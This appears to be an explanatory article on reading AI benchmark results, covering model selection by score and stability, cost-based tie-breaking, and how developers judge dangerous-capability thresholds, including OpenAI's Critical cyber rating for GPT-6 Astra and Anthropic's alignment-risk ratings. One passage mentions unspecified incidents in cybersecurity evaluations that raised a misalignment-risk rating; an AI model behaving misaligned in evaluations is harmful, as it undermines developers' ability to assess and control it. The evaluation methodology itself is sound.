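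In *CreditAudit*'s results, the two rules select the same model, Seed-1.6, which has both the highest average of the 13 models (81.9) and the top stability grade, AAA. The rules differ only for a buyer who can't use Seed-1.6 or either of the two other high-scoring AAA models. Score alone then favours Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while requiring AAA selects the weaker Qwen3-32B. A better rule would set a minimum acceptable score, reject any model that falls below it under a plausible prompt, and choose the highest average among the rest.

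For one-off questions, the subject can matter more than either figure. Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5 are half a point apart overall, but Flash-Lite led by 8 points on the science questions in GPQA and trailed by 6 on TruthfulQA. Each test had about 100 questions, so those gaps could be due to chance, and a buyer has reason to test both models on their own questions.

The advice about agents is also an inference. *CreditAudit* used only multiple-choice questions, and Song and colleagues leave cost and speed for later work.

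### Breaking a tie

If two models are too close to separate, the buyer can ask how much a real difference would be worth. The more accurate model is worth its higher price only if:

difference in success rate × cost of a failure > difference in price per task

Suppose Model A scores 79.2% and costs $1.00 per task, while Model B scores 77.2% and costs $0.40. Model A's 2-point lead is worth the extra $0.60 per task only if each failure costs more than $30 to fix. With the 36-to-26 split of disagreements from earlier, the 95% interval for the gap extends up to 5.1 points, which would lower the break-even cost to about $12 per failure. A buyer whose failures cost $5 each can therefore choose Model B without knowing which model is better. Speed can decide between models with similar scores in the same way if the buyer can put a dollar value on waiting.

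When failures are expensive, price is not enough to choose between the models, and the buyer needs to test them on its own tasks, in the harness it will use. A trial of 100 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more between models at this level. It cannot confirm a 2-point lead, but it can reveal a large weakness that the benchmark missed, for example in a programming language the benchmark hardly covers. If the trial finds no large gap either, the cheaper or faster model is a reasonable choice.

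### Judging a danger threshold

AI developers also use test results to decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

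A score that is too low is usually the worse error here. If a developer overestimates the danger, it pays for unnecessary safeguards or delays a release. If it underestimates the danger, other people may suffer the attacks. A simple rule for weighing the two is to add the protections when:

chance that the model is over the threshold > cost of needless protection / (cost of needless protection + cost of a missed danger)

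If missing a danger would be 20 times as bad as adding needless protection, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. But the developer has a commercial incentive to find no danger, since a low score on a danger test makes a release easier.

Several of the faults described earlier make a model look less capable than it is. If 30% of tasks have tests that reject every correct answer, a model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks scores 56%. OpenAI warns that such flaws can misrepresent the safety case for a model. Anyone auditing a test for dangerous capabilities should therefore start with the tasks the model failed.

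A weak harness has the same effect, and an attacker can build a better one, so the highest score across well-built harnesses is more relevant than the average. Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task scores 5%, but someone who can make 50 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 92% chance of getting one.

Suppose a developer decides in advance that passing 50% of a set of 40 hacking tasks would indicate the dangerous level, and the model passes 17, or 42.5%. The score is below the threshold, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 29% to 58%, so the result does not rule out the dangerous level. The whole interval would fall below 50% only if the model passed 13 tasks or fewer. Until the developer has better evidence, it should protect the model as if it had reached the threshold. Meanwhile, it can add tasks, repair faulty ones and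 improve the harness. Only adding tasks reliably narrows the interval, while the other two changes may raise the score.

Real thresholds are harder to apply. OpenAI, for example, defines its threshold in words, and no single benchmark score corresponds to it. In August 2026, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Before the launch, it also described its preparations for a model of that kind. By the release on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new restrictions. "Cannot rule out" was the right standard for the early results, because waiting for proof that the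 model met the threshold would have left less time to prepare.

Uncertainty can change a risk rating even without a higher score. In the system card (safety test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

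Developers sometimes use a comparison between models to judge one model's absolute level of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but it works only if the judgement about the first model was sound and the comparison covers the dangerous abilities, since a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one of them. If the developer later revises its judgement of the first model, it has to reconsider the second.
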